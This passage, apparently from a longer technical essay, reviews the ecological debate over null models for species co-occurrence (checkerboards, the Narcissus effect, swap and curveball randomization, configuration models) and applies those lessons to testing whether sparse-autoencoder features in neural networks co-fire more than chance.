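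Diamond and Michael Gilpin answered in 1982 with a long list of objections. They argued that three of the four faunas in the 1979 paper were grossly non-random, and that the test was unworkable for the fourth. Two of their objections also matter for data other than bird data.

Competition is most likely within a guild, a group of species that use similar resources. One objection to Connor and Simberloff's analysis is that it tested whole faunas, which diluted any competing pairs among many pairs that have little to compete over, such as an owl and a fruit pigeon.

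Later data show how serious this can be. Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013), in *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions*, count 11,175 pairs of species in the Bismarcks. Only 102 of these are congeneric, meaning that both species belong to the same genus. Of the congeneric pairs, 27 never share an island, or 26%, compared with 13% of the other pairs. At the lower rate there would be about 14 such congeneric pairs instead of 27. Even if competition caused the whole difference, it would add only 13 pairs to a total of 1,511, and a test based on the total would probably miss it. (The percentages don't allow for how many islands each species occupies, so the difference may have other causes.)

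Connor and Simberloff eventually accepted this objection, and restricting the test to congeneric or same-guild pairs is now standard practice.

The other objection is harder to fix. If competition has kept a species off half the islands where it could live, the low number of islands it occupies is partly a result of competition. A null model that preserves this number therefore keeps some of the effect it was supposed to remove. Robert Colwell and David Winkler named this the Narcissus effect in 1984.

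Fixing both the row and column totals can, in an extreme case, hide competition completely. Suppose two species could each live on any of ten islands, but competition has left them with five islands each and none in common. Every island then has exactly one species. All 252 tables with the same row and column totals are perfect checkerboards, so the real one looks ordinary. If the null model fixes only the number of islands per species, a perfect checkerboard has a 1 in 252 chance of occurring. With many species in the table, an island's total constrains any particular pair much less, so the problem is usually milder.

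A null model that keeps too little of the data's structure is also risky. Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, contrasts the Narcissus effect with the "Jack Horner effect", in which a test finds structure in entirely random data. Gotelli also argues that a null model can include as much structure as the data and the biology justify, provided that it leaves out the mechanism being tested.

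Diamond and Gilpin had a similar standard. Zhang reports that they wanted a null model to exclude the factor of interest and include every other important one. The two camps disagreed less about what a null model should do than about whether competition had affected the observed totals. The table can't settle that, because it records how many islands a species occupies but not the reasons it occupies that many.

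### Ninety-six tables

For decades, ecologists mostly argued over the same few tables of bird data. Gotelli and McCabe (2002), in *Species Co-occurrence*, applied a single method to 96 published tables of plants and animals, covering sites from quarter-square-meter plots to large oceanic islands. The compilers had usually wanted to list species, not study competition, so they were less likely to have picked communities where competition was obvious.

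Gotelli and McCabe randomized each table 1,000 times, keeping the row and column totals. They measured the number of pairs that never meet, the number of distinct combinations of species, and a score called the C-score. In the notation used above for features, the C-score of a pair is

(n_i − n_ij) × (n_j − n_ij)

or the number of sites with only i times the number with only j, which they averaged over all pairs in a table. The score is high when species tend to avoid each other. It doesn't require a perfect checkerboard, and it has more statistical power than the other two measures. (For a child feature that never fires without its parent, it is zero.)

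To compare tables of different sizes, they calculated a standardized effect size for each one:

(observed value − average of the randomized values) / standard deviation of the randomized values

If the null model were right, these values would average zero, and about 95% would fall between −2 and 2. The average was 2.63 for the C-score, 1.25 for the number of pairs that never occur together and −0.63 for the number of combinations. All three differ from zero in the direction Diamond's rules predict. But the last two averages are within the normal range for a single table, so many of these communities would have looked unremarkable on those measures if someone had studied each one alone.

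The effect was stronger in plants and warm-blooded animals than in cold-blooded animals. Ants were an exception and resembled the warm-blooded groups, but there were only three tables of ants. Latitude, site area, and whether the sites were on islands or continents made no detectable difference. Larger tables tended to have larger effects because they give the test more power, but the differences between groups remained after Gotelli and McCabe controlled for table size.

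In most of these communities, species share fewer sites than expected by chance, and Gotelli and McCabe write that their findings settle the controversy over this pattern. A fixed-fixed null model can therefore detect structure despite the Narcissus effect. Dilution should also have weakened the result, since many of the tables mix species from different guilds.

An earlier survey by Dolph Schluter found random or slightly positive patterns. Its null model implicitly treated all sites as equally likely to hold a species, and Gotelli and McCabe suggest that differences between the sites could have masked the negative associations. Schluter also used a different measure, so the null model may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

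The cause of the pattern was still unknown. Two species can form a "habitat checkerboard" because one needs forest and the other grassland, or a "historical checkerboard" because they evolved in different places and never spread. Gotelli and McCabe say that statistics based only on presence and absence can't determine the cause.

### The map that the table left out

By 2013 Connor and Simberloff, now writing with Michael Collins, had found a flaw in their own approach. A table of ones and zeros doesn't record where the islands are, so two species that never share an island might live at opposite ends of the archipelago. Diamond had meant species whose islands are interspersed. Connor and colleagues take responsibility for some of the resulting confusion.

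They defined a "true checkerboard" as a pair of species that share at least one island group but no island, and whose ranges overlap more than they would if the species were distributed independently. They drew a species' range as the smallest convex outline around all of its islands. In their 1,000 randomized tables for the Bismarcks and the Solomons, a species could move only within the island groups where it really occurs. Vanuatu has no defined groups, so they dropped that requirement there. The results for congeneric pairs were as follows.

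| | Vanuatu | Bismarck Archipelago | Solomon Islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 56 | 150 | 141 |
| Islands | 28 | 41 | 142 |
| Congeneric pairs | 12 | 102 | 97 |
| Pairs that never share an island | 0 | 27 | 23 |
| Of these, pairs with overlapping ranges | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| True checkerboards | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Two pairs in the Bismarcks counted as true checkerboards when they only had to overlap more than the average randomized pair. Neither qualified when the overlap also had to be statistically significant, even at a lenient 20% level.

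This is good evidence that true checkerboards are rare in these islands, but weaker evidence about competition. By the paper's estimate, the test had only about a 54% chance of detecting a single true congeneric checkerboard in the Bismarcks, though it can't have missed many, because there were at most ten candidates. The definition also makes it hard for pairs of widespread species to qualify, because ranges that would overlap almost completely by chance have little room to overlap significantly more.

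Connor and colleagues also compared pairs of related species, which might compete, with pairs of unrelated species, which probably don't. They plotted the number of islands each pair shares against how much the two species' ranges overlap, and found no significant difference between the two groups. This comparison is useful because both groups come from the same islands and surveys, so whatever else the null model leaves out should affect both to some extent.

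On the other side, Sanderson, Diamond and Pimm (2011) had already criticized an earlier Bismarck study by Collins, Simberloff and Connor in *Response to Collins et al. (2011)*. They said it ignored over 80% of the available data and used far too few randomized tables, and argued that fixing these problems would have strengthened the case for competition. In 2015 they objected that the new study should have compared species' entire ranges instead of taking one archipelago at a time. They also wanted it to include maps of the ranges and records of vagrants, which are birds that reach an island without settling there.

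Connor, Collins and Simberloff replied the same year, under the same title as their 2013 paper. They pointed out that nobody had analyzed entire ranges and that the critics' only example was the pair of cuckoo-doves. Those two species occur in the same island groups but never share an island. Their ranges did not overlap significantly more than chance predicts, which can't be judged by looking at a map. Vagrants show that a species can reach an island, but it may fail to settle because too few birds arrive, the habitat is wrong or there are predators.

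### Co-occurrence is poor evidence of interaction

Zhang argues that even a good null model can't reveal whether species compete, though much of this dispute assumed it would. Rejecting random colonization doesn't establish competition, because habitat, dispersal, predators and disease can also separate species. The test can also miss competition that is present. Closely related species tend to disperse about equally well, which brings them to the same islands, while competition drives them apart. These two effects can cancel, leaving a table that looks random.

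Connor and Simberloff had conceded much of this in 1983, when they wrote that identifying or ruling out a mechanism would probably require experimental evidence. Zhang therefore limits null models to showing that a striking pattern may have a more ordinary explanation.

Co-occurrence can even give the opposite sign to the interaction measured in experiments. Holt's *Reflections on the Challenge of Inferring Ecological Interactions from Spatial Data* describes a check of one co-occurrence score on desert rodents and wild cats. The score indicated positive interactions among the rodents, but experiments show negative ones. The rodents' need for the same kind of desert could produce this result, although we can't confirm that from the score alone. The result for the cats depended on which database the researchers used.

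In *Co-occurrence is not evidence of ecological interactions* (2020), Guillaume Blanchet, Kevin Cazelles and Dominique Gravel draw on probability, sampling and ecological theory to argue that a significant association between two species is poor evidence that they interact, and that the lack of an association is poor evidence that they don't. One difficulty is that a single co-occurrence count can't represent opposite effects, as when foxes benefit from rabbits but rabbits suffer from foxes.

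### From islands to tokens

The ecological terms have close counterparts in a neural network.

| Ecology | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Species | Feature |
| Island or other site | Token, block or document |
| Number of islands a species occupies | Number of tokens on which a feature fires |
| Number of species on an island | L0 of a token |
| Shared habitat | Shared topic |
| Competition or another interaction | Influence of one feature on another |

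The main difference is that ecologists mostly looked for species that occur together too rarely, while interpretability researchers usually look for features that fire together too often. Shared habitat can hide competition by bringing competitors to the same place, whereas a shared topic produces the co-firing that researchers are looking for. A shared topic is more like a habitat checkerboard, in which habitat, not interaction between species, creates the expected pattern.

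Connor and Simberloff's demand applies well to neural networks. Before explaining why a group of features fires together, a researcher should show that the features' firing rates and the number of features active per token wouldn't produce the same pattern alone.

Diamond and Gilpin's dilution objection is stronger for features than for birds, because there are so many more pairs. If 10,000 of the 128 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,000 features were real associations with a phi of 0.5, they would raise the average absolute phi, the measure Levinson uses, by only 0.00004. In a sample of a million tokens, sampling error alone gives an average of about 0.0008 for reasonably common features. The average can therefore look unremarkable even when thousands of pairs are strongly associated. It's better to choose the candidate pairs in advance, for instance by the similarity of their directions,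 and compare them with other pairs from the same text, as Connor and colleagues did with related and unrelated birds.

The Narcissus effect also applies to SAE features. Suppose two features could both respond to a concept that appears on 2,000 tokens in a million, but the SAE has divided the tokens between them, 1,000 each, so they never co-fire. At their observed rates, the expected number of co-firings is 1, and the chance of seeing none is 37%. Had each fired on all 2,000 tokens, the expected number would have been 4, and the chance of seeing none only 2%. Dividing the tokens prevents co-firing but also lowers the firing totals that the null model holds fixed. Similarly, a null model that fixes L0 can't show how features in a TopK SAE displace each other.

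Small samples are less of a problem for neural networks than they were for the ecologists. Connor and colleagues had 41 islands in the Bismarcks and few pairs left once they took geography into account. Someone studying features can restrict a test to computer code and still have millions of tokens. But with that much data, a test will reject the null model even for an association as weak as pair A's, so the size of an association matters more than its statistical significance.

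Tokens also aren't independent, because neighboring tokens tend to activate similar features. Islands aren't fully independent either, and Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) list spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby sites to resemble each other, among the challenges for null models. The problem is probably worse in text, where a million tokens may come from only a thousand documents.

Neural network researchers' largest advantage over ecologists is that they can run controlled experiments. They can rerun a network on the same text with one feature removed and everything else unchanged, whereas ecologists have no second Bismarck Archipelago where the birds don't compete. Connor and Simberloff thought ecology would need evidence from experiments like these.

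## Randomizing the activation matrix: which totals to hold fixed

Connor and Simberloff randomized a whole table of birds and islands instead of calculating an expected count for one pair at a time. Interpretability researchers can do the same with an activation matrix. They make many randomized copies, count the co-firings in each, and check whether the real counts are unusual compared with those in the copies. Every copy has some of the same totals as the real matrix, and the result depends on which totals are held fixed.

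A matrix with three features and three tokens is small enough to list every possible copy.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature A** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Feature B** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Feature C** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **L0** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Features A and C co-fire once, on token 2, and the other two pairs never co-fire. Of the 126 ways to arrange four firings in nine cells, 27 keep every feature's real row total, and 5 of those also keep every token's real L0. The average co-firing counts over each set are as follows.

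| What the copies keep | Arrangements | A and C | A and B | B and C | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firings | 126 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Row totals | 27 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Row and column totals | 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| *Real matrix* | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The single co-firing of A and C is two, three or five times the expected count, depending on the null model.

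### From a full shuffle to fixed-fixed

A full shuffle keeps only the total number of firings. It predicts the same co-firing count for every pair of features, so it can't separate association from frequency. In a dictionary of 16,384 features with an average L0 of 50, that count is about 9 per million tokens. The features for tokens that begin with R and T would co-fire 25,600 times per million tokens if they were independent, but compared with a full shuffle, that would look like a 2,700-fold excess.

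Keeping the row totals fixes this. Each feature's firings move to random tokens, but their number stays the same. For a single pair nobody has to run the shuffle, because there is an exact formula. If feature i fires on n_i of N tokens and the n_j firings of feature j land on random tokens, the chance that exactly x of them land where i fires is

P(x) = C(n_i, x) × C(N − n_i, n_j − x) / C(N, n_j)

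where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, and its average is the usual n_i × n_j / N. Adding up P(x) from the observed count upward gives the hypergeometric test. It is the one-sided form of Fisher's exact test, which gave 7 in 100 million for pair B.

Veech (2011), in *Beyond randomization*, proposed an exact calculation like this for species, partly because nobody can tell whether a set of random copies covers all the possibilities. In most of Veech's datasets, 10–75% of species pairs occurred together more often than expected, and only 2–10% less often. Veech concludes that habitat and dispersal matter more than competition. But the hypergeometric formula treats all sites as equally likely to hold a species, so some of the positive pairs may arise only because some sites have more species than others. Gotelli and McCabe, who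 held both sets of totals fixed, found the opposite tendency in their 96 tables.

Row totals also matter when comparing dictionaries. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts the features of a new type of SAE into those shared with a reference SAE and those that seem novel. The seemingly novel features have a median firing rate of 0.8–1.0%, compared with 2.5% or more for the shared ones. A null model matched on firing rate explains a substantial part of the apparent novelty.

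The fixed-fixed null also keeps each token's L0, so it controls for differences in how many features fire on each token, but not for topic. The two features that fire only on code, and independently of each other within code, would still have a lift of about 10 if L0 were the same in code as elsewhere. Removing that effect requires a null model that also preserves document structure.

### Gotelli's comparison of nine null models

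Gotelli (2000), in *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns*, tested how often nine null models find patterns in random data. Each model makes the row totals equal on average, proportional to the real totals on average, or exactly fixed, and treats the column totals in one of the same three ways.

Gotelli started with a table of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands and used its totals to build 100 random matrices by each of four methods. One method placed all the occurrences at random, one placed each species' occurrences on the islands with equal probability, one favored islands with more species, and one favored larger islands. Gotelli tested every matrix with each null model and four measures of co-occurrence, using 1,000 randomizations per test. A sound test should reject the null hypothesis for about 10% of these matrices, 5% in each direction.

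| Null model | Rejected, using the C-score | Rejected, average over the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | 76% | 49% |
| Column totals fixed, species equally common | 77% | 70% |
| Both totals proportional on average | 56% | 40% |
| Row totals fixed, sites weighted by column total | 27% | 14% |
| Row totals fixed, sites equal | 8% | 6% |
| Both totals fixed | 10% | 6% |

Null models that let the row totals vary did badly. (The fixed-fixed average covers three measures. The fourth, the variance ratio, depends only on the totals and so never changes.)

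The choice of null can even reverse the conclusion. The real finches have a C-score of 3.79, and higher scores mean that species avoid each other more. A full shuffle gives an average of 7.21, which makes the finches seem to seek each other out, while the fixed-fixed null gives 2.75, which makes them seem to avoid each other.

To measure power, Gotelli took a 20 × 20 matrix in which 100 of the 190 species pairs never occur together, and gradually scrambled the cells within each row. The C-score with the fixed-fixed null still detected the pattern when about half the cells had moved. Tests based on counts of perfect checkerboards or of distinct species combinations often failed to detect it after very little scrambling. This is good evidence that fixing both totals still leaves something to detect, at least for a pattern this strong.

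Gotelli recommends always keeping the row totals and choosing how to treat the columns based on the data. Fixed-fixed suits lists of species from islands, which differ in size and quality. Equal columns suit standardized samples from similar places, such as ants from 25 identical pitfall traps in one field. Gotelli also recommends comparing several null models on the same data, because the differences show which assumption produces a result.

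### Why L0 matters

All tokens are the same size, so a token is more like a pitfall trap than an island, and Gotelli's advice would favor holding only the row totals fixed. In those tests, the column totals made surprisingly little difference. But an effect too small to detect on 19 islands can be obvious in a million tokens, and the column totals (L0) vary a lot in many SAEs.

Suppose half the tokens have an L0 of around 20 and half around 80, and every feature is four times as likely to fire on the high-L0 tokens. A feature with an overall firing rate of 2% then fires on 0.8% of the low-L0 tokens and 3.2% of the high-L0 ones. For two such features, the independence formula predicts 400 co-firings in a million tokens. If they are independent within each half, they will co-fire about 544 times, 32 on the low-L0 tokens and 512 on the high-L0 ones.

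A count of 544 against an expected 400 is a lift of 1.36, and every pair of features in the dictionary has this lift even without a specific link between the two. The count is more than seven standard deviations above 400, so the hypergeometric test would show a significant association. Rankings by lift would not change, because the factor is the same for every pair, but any cutoff based on a lift of 1 or on statistical significance would be wrong.

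The size of this effect follows from counting pairs. If ℓ features fire on a token, ℓ(ℓ − 1)/2 pairs co-fire there. When all features are equally common and the dictionary is large, the baseline lift is therefore

average of L0 × (L0 − 1) / (average L0)² = 1 + (variance of L0 − average L0) / (average L0)²

If L0 is exactly 20 on half the tokens and 80 on the rest, this gives 1.34. The value is slightly below 1.36 because each token's count is held exactly, so each feature that fires leaves one fewer place for the others.

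A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on every token. If all k values are positive, the variance of L0 is zero, so only this competition for places affects the baseline, which falls to (k − 1)/k. For k = 16 the baseline is about 0.94, so a pair with a lift of exactly 1 co-fires slightly more than the null model predicts. For k = 1 no pair can co-fire. Baker and Li used k = 256, which puts the baseline above 0.99, so the correction hardly matters.

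Uneven firing rates can make the shortfall larger. If the same 8 features always fill 8 of the 16 places, the remaining features share the other 8, and the baseline for pairs of those remaining features is 7/8, or about 0.88. Pairs that include one of the 8 permanent features have a lift of exactly 1. The (k − 1)/k formula would therefore be slightly wrong for every pair.

### Swaps and trades

A randomized copy of the matrix is easy to make if only the row totals must match the original. Matching the column totals as well is harder, and the usual method is to start from the real matrix and make many small random changes that keep all the totals the same.

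The oldest method is the checkerboard swap:

1. Choose two features and two tokens at random.
2. Check whether each feature fires on exactly one of the two tokens, and not on the same one.
3. If so, exchange them, so that each feature fires on the other token instead.

In the small matrix, A fires on token 2 but not token 1, and B fires on token 1 but not token 2. After the swap, A fires on token 1 and B fires on tokens 2 and 3. Each feature and each token has the same number of firings as before.

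Repeating attempts until a swap succeeds, and recording the matrix only then, gives a biased sample. This process visits each arrangement in proportion to the number of swaps available from it. The small matrix above has four possible swaps, while each of the other four arrangements with the same totals has three. The process is therefore at this matrix 4/16 of the time, or 25% instead of 20%, which would overstate how often A and C co-fire by chance.

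The trial swap removes the bias by counting a failed attempt as a step that leaves the matrix unchanged. The researcher decides in advance how many swaps to attempt. There are nine ways to choose two features and two tokens here, so each possible swap has a probability of 1/9, as does its reverse. In the long run, all five arrangements are equally common.

Most attempted swaps fail. *A Fast MCMC for the Uniform Sampling of Binary Matrices* (2019) gives the example of Darwin's finches, where only about 3% of the 10,608 possible choices of two rows and two columns allow a swap. Success is even rarer in sparse matrices. With an average L0 of 50 in a dictionary of 16,384, and firings scattered at random, only about one attempt in 54,000 would succeed. Fewer attempts fail if we choose two firings at random, instead of two features and two tokens, and exchange their tokens unless either feature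 already fires on its new token.

Strona, Nappo and colleagues (2014), in *A fast and unbiased procedure to randomize ecological binary matrices*, found a faster method, which they named the curveball algorithm. They compare it to children trading baseball cards, one card for one card, where nobody wants a duplicate. No trade changes how many cards a child has or how many children own a given card. For features, the cards are the tokens on which they fire:

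1. Choose two features at random and list the tokens on which each fires.
2. Set aside the tokens that are on both lists.
3. Pool the rest and deal them back at random, giving each feature as many as it had.

If A and B trade in the small matrix, the pool contains all three tokens. A gets one of them and B gets the other two, so a single trade can lead to any of three arrangements. With longer lists, one trade does the work of hundreds of swaps. (In the version that Strona and colleagues describe, the two sides exchange a random number of tokens instead of pooling them. Carstens, Hamann and colleagues (2018), in *Parallel and I/O-efficient Randomisation of Massive Networks using Global Curveball Trades*, use the pool.)

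Strona and colleagues checked for bias on a 3 × 3 matrix with the same totals as the one above. After five trades, each of the five arrangements had a probability between 19.2% and 20.8%, whatever the starting point. On a half-filled 100 × 100 matrix, the curveball algorithm scrambled the cells as fully in fewer than 200 trades as about 50,000 attempted swaps did. It was about 20 times faster on that matrix, and about 70 times faster when only 10% of the cells were filled. Carstens has since proved that the original algorithm samples uniformly, according to *Non-Uniform Sampling of Fixed Margin Binary Matrices* (2020), which extends the method to cases where some cells are more likely to be filled than others.

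It is less certain how many trades are enough. The mixing time is the number needed before the copy no longer depends on the starting matrix. Carstens and Kleer (2017), in *Comparing the Switch and Curveball Markov Chains for Sampling Binary Matrices*, proved that curveball mixes rapidly whenever one of the standard swap methods does. But Carstens, Hamann and colleagues call the proven bounds for swaps impractical, and say that people usually make a number of swaps proportional to the number of ones in the matrix. The RDocumentation manual page for *fastball*, a fast version of curveball, gives a default of five trades per row.

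Gionis, Mannila and colleagues brought this approach from ecology to data mining in *Assessing Data Mining Results via Swap Randomization* (2006). They point out that a chi-squared test assesses particular items, not the whole dataset, and is hard to apply to complex results such as sets of patterns. With randomization, a researcher can rerun the entire analysis on each randomized copy and compare the results. For example, someone who clusters SAE features could cluster the copies too and check whether they produce groups as tight as the real ones.

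*Tell Me Something I Don't Know* (Hanhijärvi, Ojala and colleagues, 2020) also holds fixed what an earlier analysis found, such as clusters or particular co-occurrence counts. If a new result also appears in the randomized copies, the earlier finding already accounts for it. A claim about feature families could be tested this way by holding the known lobes fixed.

### Fitting a probability to each cell

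A configuration model avoids the random copies. It gives every cell of the matrix its own probability of being a one, chosen so that the totals are right on average. *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks* (2016) derives the probability that feature i fires on token t as

p_it = x_i y_t / (1 + x_i y_t)

with one fitted number x_i for each feature and one fitted number y_t for each token. This is the maximum-entropy solution, which means that it assumes nothing beyond the totals. The expected co-firing count of i and j is the sum of p_it × p_jt over all tokens.

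For sparse data, the row total times the column total, divided by the total number of firings, approximates the probability without any fitting. *Flow of online misinformation during the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) uses this approximation for a network of social media users in which 0.36% of the possible links exist. An SAE with an average L0 of 50 and 16,384 features is about as sparse, with 0.31% of the cells in its activation matrix filled. The approximation fails only for very dense features. In that SAE, a feature that fires on 70% of tokens would get a probability of 1.12 on a token with an L0 of 80.

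From this shortcut, Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, derive an expected count of

(n_i × n_j / N) × (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the variance of the column totals divided by the square of their average. For L0 values of 20 and 80, ρ is 900/2,500, which gives 1.36 again.

They also compared the methods on three real datasets by counting the pairs of rows that share significantly more columns than expected after correcting for the number of pairs tested.

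| | Organisms and gene families | Countries and exports | Ingredients and recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows × columns | 66 × 4,873 | 226 × 1,348 | 508 × 4,454 |
| Share of cells filled | 26% | 10.8% | 1.15% |
| ρ | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Significant pairs, fixed-fixed | 882 | 672 | 373 |
| Significant pairs, hypergeometric | 2,067 | 1,532 | 293 |
| Significant pairs, configuration model | 604 | 291 | 228 |

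For the organisms and the countries, the hypergeometric test found every pair that fixed-fixed found, and more than twice as many in total. It ignores the differences between columns, so its expected counts are too low. The configuration model gets the expected counts nearly right but misses many pairs, because its totals vary from copy to copy, which spreads out the co-occurrence counts. Catalano and Mantegna treat fixed-fixed as a benchmark, not as the truth. Cimini, Carra and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-validation of bipartite network projections*, found the same order in data on countries and scientific fields. The hypergeometric test accepted the most pairs and the configuration model the fewest, with up to tenfold differences at the same significance threshold.

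The recipes behave differently because their column totals hardly vary, as in a TopK SAE. Catalano and Mantegna kept only recipes with five main ingredients and up to four common extras such as salt. The average total is about 5.9, which would give a baseline lift of about 0.85 if all the ingredients were equally common. The hypergeometric test assumes a baseline of 1, which is probably why it missed 80 of the 373 pairs.

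For most SAE features, the configuration model should do better than it did on these datasets. Cimini and colleagues calculate how much the variance grows when row totals are matched only on average instead of exactly. Their formula gives an increase of 50% for two features that each fire on 20% of tokens, but only 2% for two that each fire on 1%. The model is still unsuitable for TopK SAEs with a small k, because when every token has the same L0 it gives the same expected count as independence.

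### The cost for a real dictionary

A matrix of 16,384 features by 10 million tokens has 164 billion cells, but with an average L0 of 50 it has only 500 million firings. Stored as a list of token numbers for each feature, these fit in about 2 gigabytes. Strona and colleagues recommend trading between feature lists or between token lists, whichever are fewer, which here means the feature lists.

At five trades per feature, one random copy takes about 82,000 trades. The two lists in a trade together contain about 61,000 tokens on average, so the trades process about 5 billion entries. Counting the co-firings takes longer. A token with 50 firings has 1,225 pairs, and the whole matrix has about 12 billion. At 100 million steps a second, a copy takes about three minutes, and 1,000 copies take two days on one processor core. Since each copy can start from the real matrix, the work is easy to divide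 between cores.

Five trades per feature is probably too few for dense features. Each feature takes part in about ten trades, and a trade can't move more tokens than the shorter list contains. A feature that fires on 20% of the tokens has 2 million firings, and its partners have about 30,000 each on average, so after ten trades at least 85% of its firings would still be on their original tokens. Strona and colleagues mention a sensible check from earlier work on swaps, which is to increase their number until the results stop changing.

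Testing significance takes far more computation. Catalano and Mantegna generate at least as many copies as the number of pairs divided by the significance level, so that they can measure the smallest relevant probability. For 134 million pairs and a level of 5%, that means 2.7 billion copies, which would take roughly 15,000 years on the same core. A researcher can instead use 1,000 copies to estimate each pair's average and standard deviation, or test only a short list of pairs.

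The configuration model takes much less computation. All tokens with the same L0 share the same y, so 10 million tokens reduce to perhaps a few hundred distinct values, and computing the expected counts for all 134 million pairs takes minutes. With the shortcut, each pair takes one multiplication.

### When fixed-fixed is too strict

In the small matrix, all five arrangements that keep both sets of totals have exactly one co-firing. In any matrix, the number of co-firing pairs on a token depends only on its L0, so the total over all pairs is the same in every copy. A fixed-fixed null can therefore test which features co-fire, but not whether features in general co-fire more than independent ones would. EcoSim's *Co-occurrence*, the manual for Gotelli's null model software, describes a statistic for that question called the variance ratio, which divides the variance of the column totals by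 the variance they would have if the rows were independent. In the example with L0 values of 20 and 80, the ratio would be about 18 rather than the 1 expected under independence, but only a null model that lets L0 vary can test it.

Differences in L0 can also result from the association under study. Suppose a random set of 20 rare features fires on each token, and a module of 60 features fires together on half the tokens and never on the rest. L0 is again 20 on half the tokens and 80 on the other half, but now because of the module. Any two features in the module have a lift of 2. A configuration model fitted to the same totals expects them to co-fire on about 31% of tokens instead of 25%, so the ratio of observed to expected falls to 1.6. The null model includes part of the module's effect in its expected rate, much as the Narcissus effect hides competition. Here the row-only null gives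 the better estimate of how strongly the features are associated, and the gap between the two results shows how much of the association coincides with differences in L0.

The problem is worst when someone randomizes only the features of interest. With two features, a column total of 2 means that both fire on that token, so every randomized copy has the observed co-firing count and the pair can't look unusual. A family of ten features is less extreme, but a token on which all ten fire still can't change. The column totals should come from the whole dictionary, even if the question is about one small family.

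Ulrich and Gotelli (2012) raise a different objection: if chance assembled a community, its row and column totals would vary by chance too. They propose a null model in which both sets of totals vary but match the observed totals on average. This matters most for features with low counts. A feature that fired 20 times in a million tokens could easily have fired 15 or 25 times in another million, but a fixed-fixed null holds its total at exactly 20.

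## Topic, position and repetition: when tokens are not independent observations

Most features fire mainly in certain kinds of text, on certain words or at certain positions, and often several times in quick succession. Even a fixed-fixed null can break these patterns, for example by moving a firing from a line of Python to a line of poetry. A null model that ignores them gives the wrong expected co-firing count for most pairs of features and understates how much the count varies by chance.

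### One pair, two correct answers

The two features that fire only in code have a lift of 10 over the whole corpus and 1 within code, where they are independent.

The figure of 10 is the right one for judging whether two features turn up in the same kind of text. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) builds topic models, which sort documents by theme, out of SAE features. For each document, it counts the tokens on which a feature exceeds the 80th percentile of its own nonzero values. A null model that removed shared topics would remove the structure a topic model is meant to find. An auditor who wants to predict one feature from another in ordinary text also needs the figure of 10.

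The within-code lift of 1 is the right one to use if the claim is that something more than topic links the features, for example that both respond to the same programming construct. The two lifts can even fall on opposite sides of 1. If the pair co-fired on 500 code tokens instead of 1,000, its lift would be 5 overall and 0.5 within code.

Controlling for topic can hide a real feature family when the parent feature coincides with the topic. Suppose a parent feature fires on every code token and nowhere else, and its child fires on some of those tokens. If code makes up a tenth of all tokens, the overall lift is 10. Within code the lift is exactly 1, because the parent fires on every token there, whether or not the child does.

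If two features are independent within each topic, their overall lift is

1 + (covariance of their firing rates across topics) / (p_i × p_j)

The lift equals 1 only if the covariance is zero, which is rare. If a corpus had ten equally common topics and each feature fired in only one, about a tenth of the pairs would have a lift of 10 and the rest a lift of zero, so no pair would look independent.

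### Nonsense correlations

The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a 2021 satire of a common statistical error, in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Neural activity and prices both drift slowly, so they are likely to rise or fall together over any given stretch.

In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten neurons and an unrelated behavior over 200 trials. A standard regression test found a significant relationship between them in all 1,000 simulations, because it treated each trial as independent of the one before.

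Yes/no data have the same problem. In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020), Harris generated pairs of unrelated 300-step sequences of ones and zeros. At each step, a sequence's value had a 10% chance of being redrawn at random. Fisher's exact test usually rejected independence, because neighboring steps are so alike that 300 of them carry about as much evidence as 31 independent ones.

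Features that fire in bursts behave similarly. For example, a corpus might have 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and two unrelated features might each fire on 100 tokens in each of ten documents. Their expected co-firing count is 1, which is correct on average. But about nine in ten such pairs share no document and never co-fire, while the tenth shares one document and co-fires about ten times. The hypergeometric test gives ten or more co-firings a probability of about one in 10 million.

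Checking the result on held-out data helps only if whole documents are held out. When Harris held out random time points, the unrelated neurons seemed to improve the predictions in every simulation. Holding out unbroken stretches of the same session still gave false positives in 54% of simulations for a yes/no behavior and 92% for a continuous one. Harris defines a correlation between time series as a relationship that holds across repeats of the experiment, not across moments within one, and for text the closest equivalent to a repeat is another document.

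Language models' activations depend heavily on what came before. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the preceding 500 tokens' activations could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Any 500 vectors would account for some of it, so they plot a baseline for comparison. The correlations also change with position in the text, and the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grows steadily. A feature's firings at token 10 and token 900 of the same document are therefore not interchangeable.

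### Shuffling within groups of similar tokens

The simplest repair is a stratified shuffle:

1. Divide the tokens into groups, such as documents.
2. Move each feature's firings to random tokens within the same group, separately for each feature.
3. Count the co-firings and repeat.

The average count needs no shuffling. If group s has N_s tokens, and the features fire on n_is and n_js of them, the expected co-firing count is the sum over all groups of

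n_is × n_js / N_s

For the code pair, with code and everything else as the two groups, this gives 10,000 × 10,000 / 100,000, or 1,000.

Grouping tokens by domain controls for broad topics but not for narrower differences, such as between Python and JavaScript. Grouping by document controls for those too, as long as each document covers only one subject.

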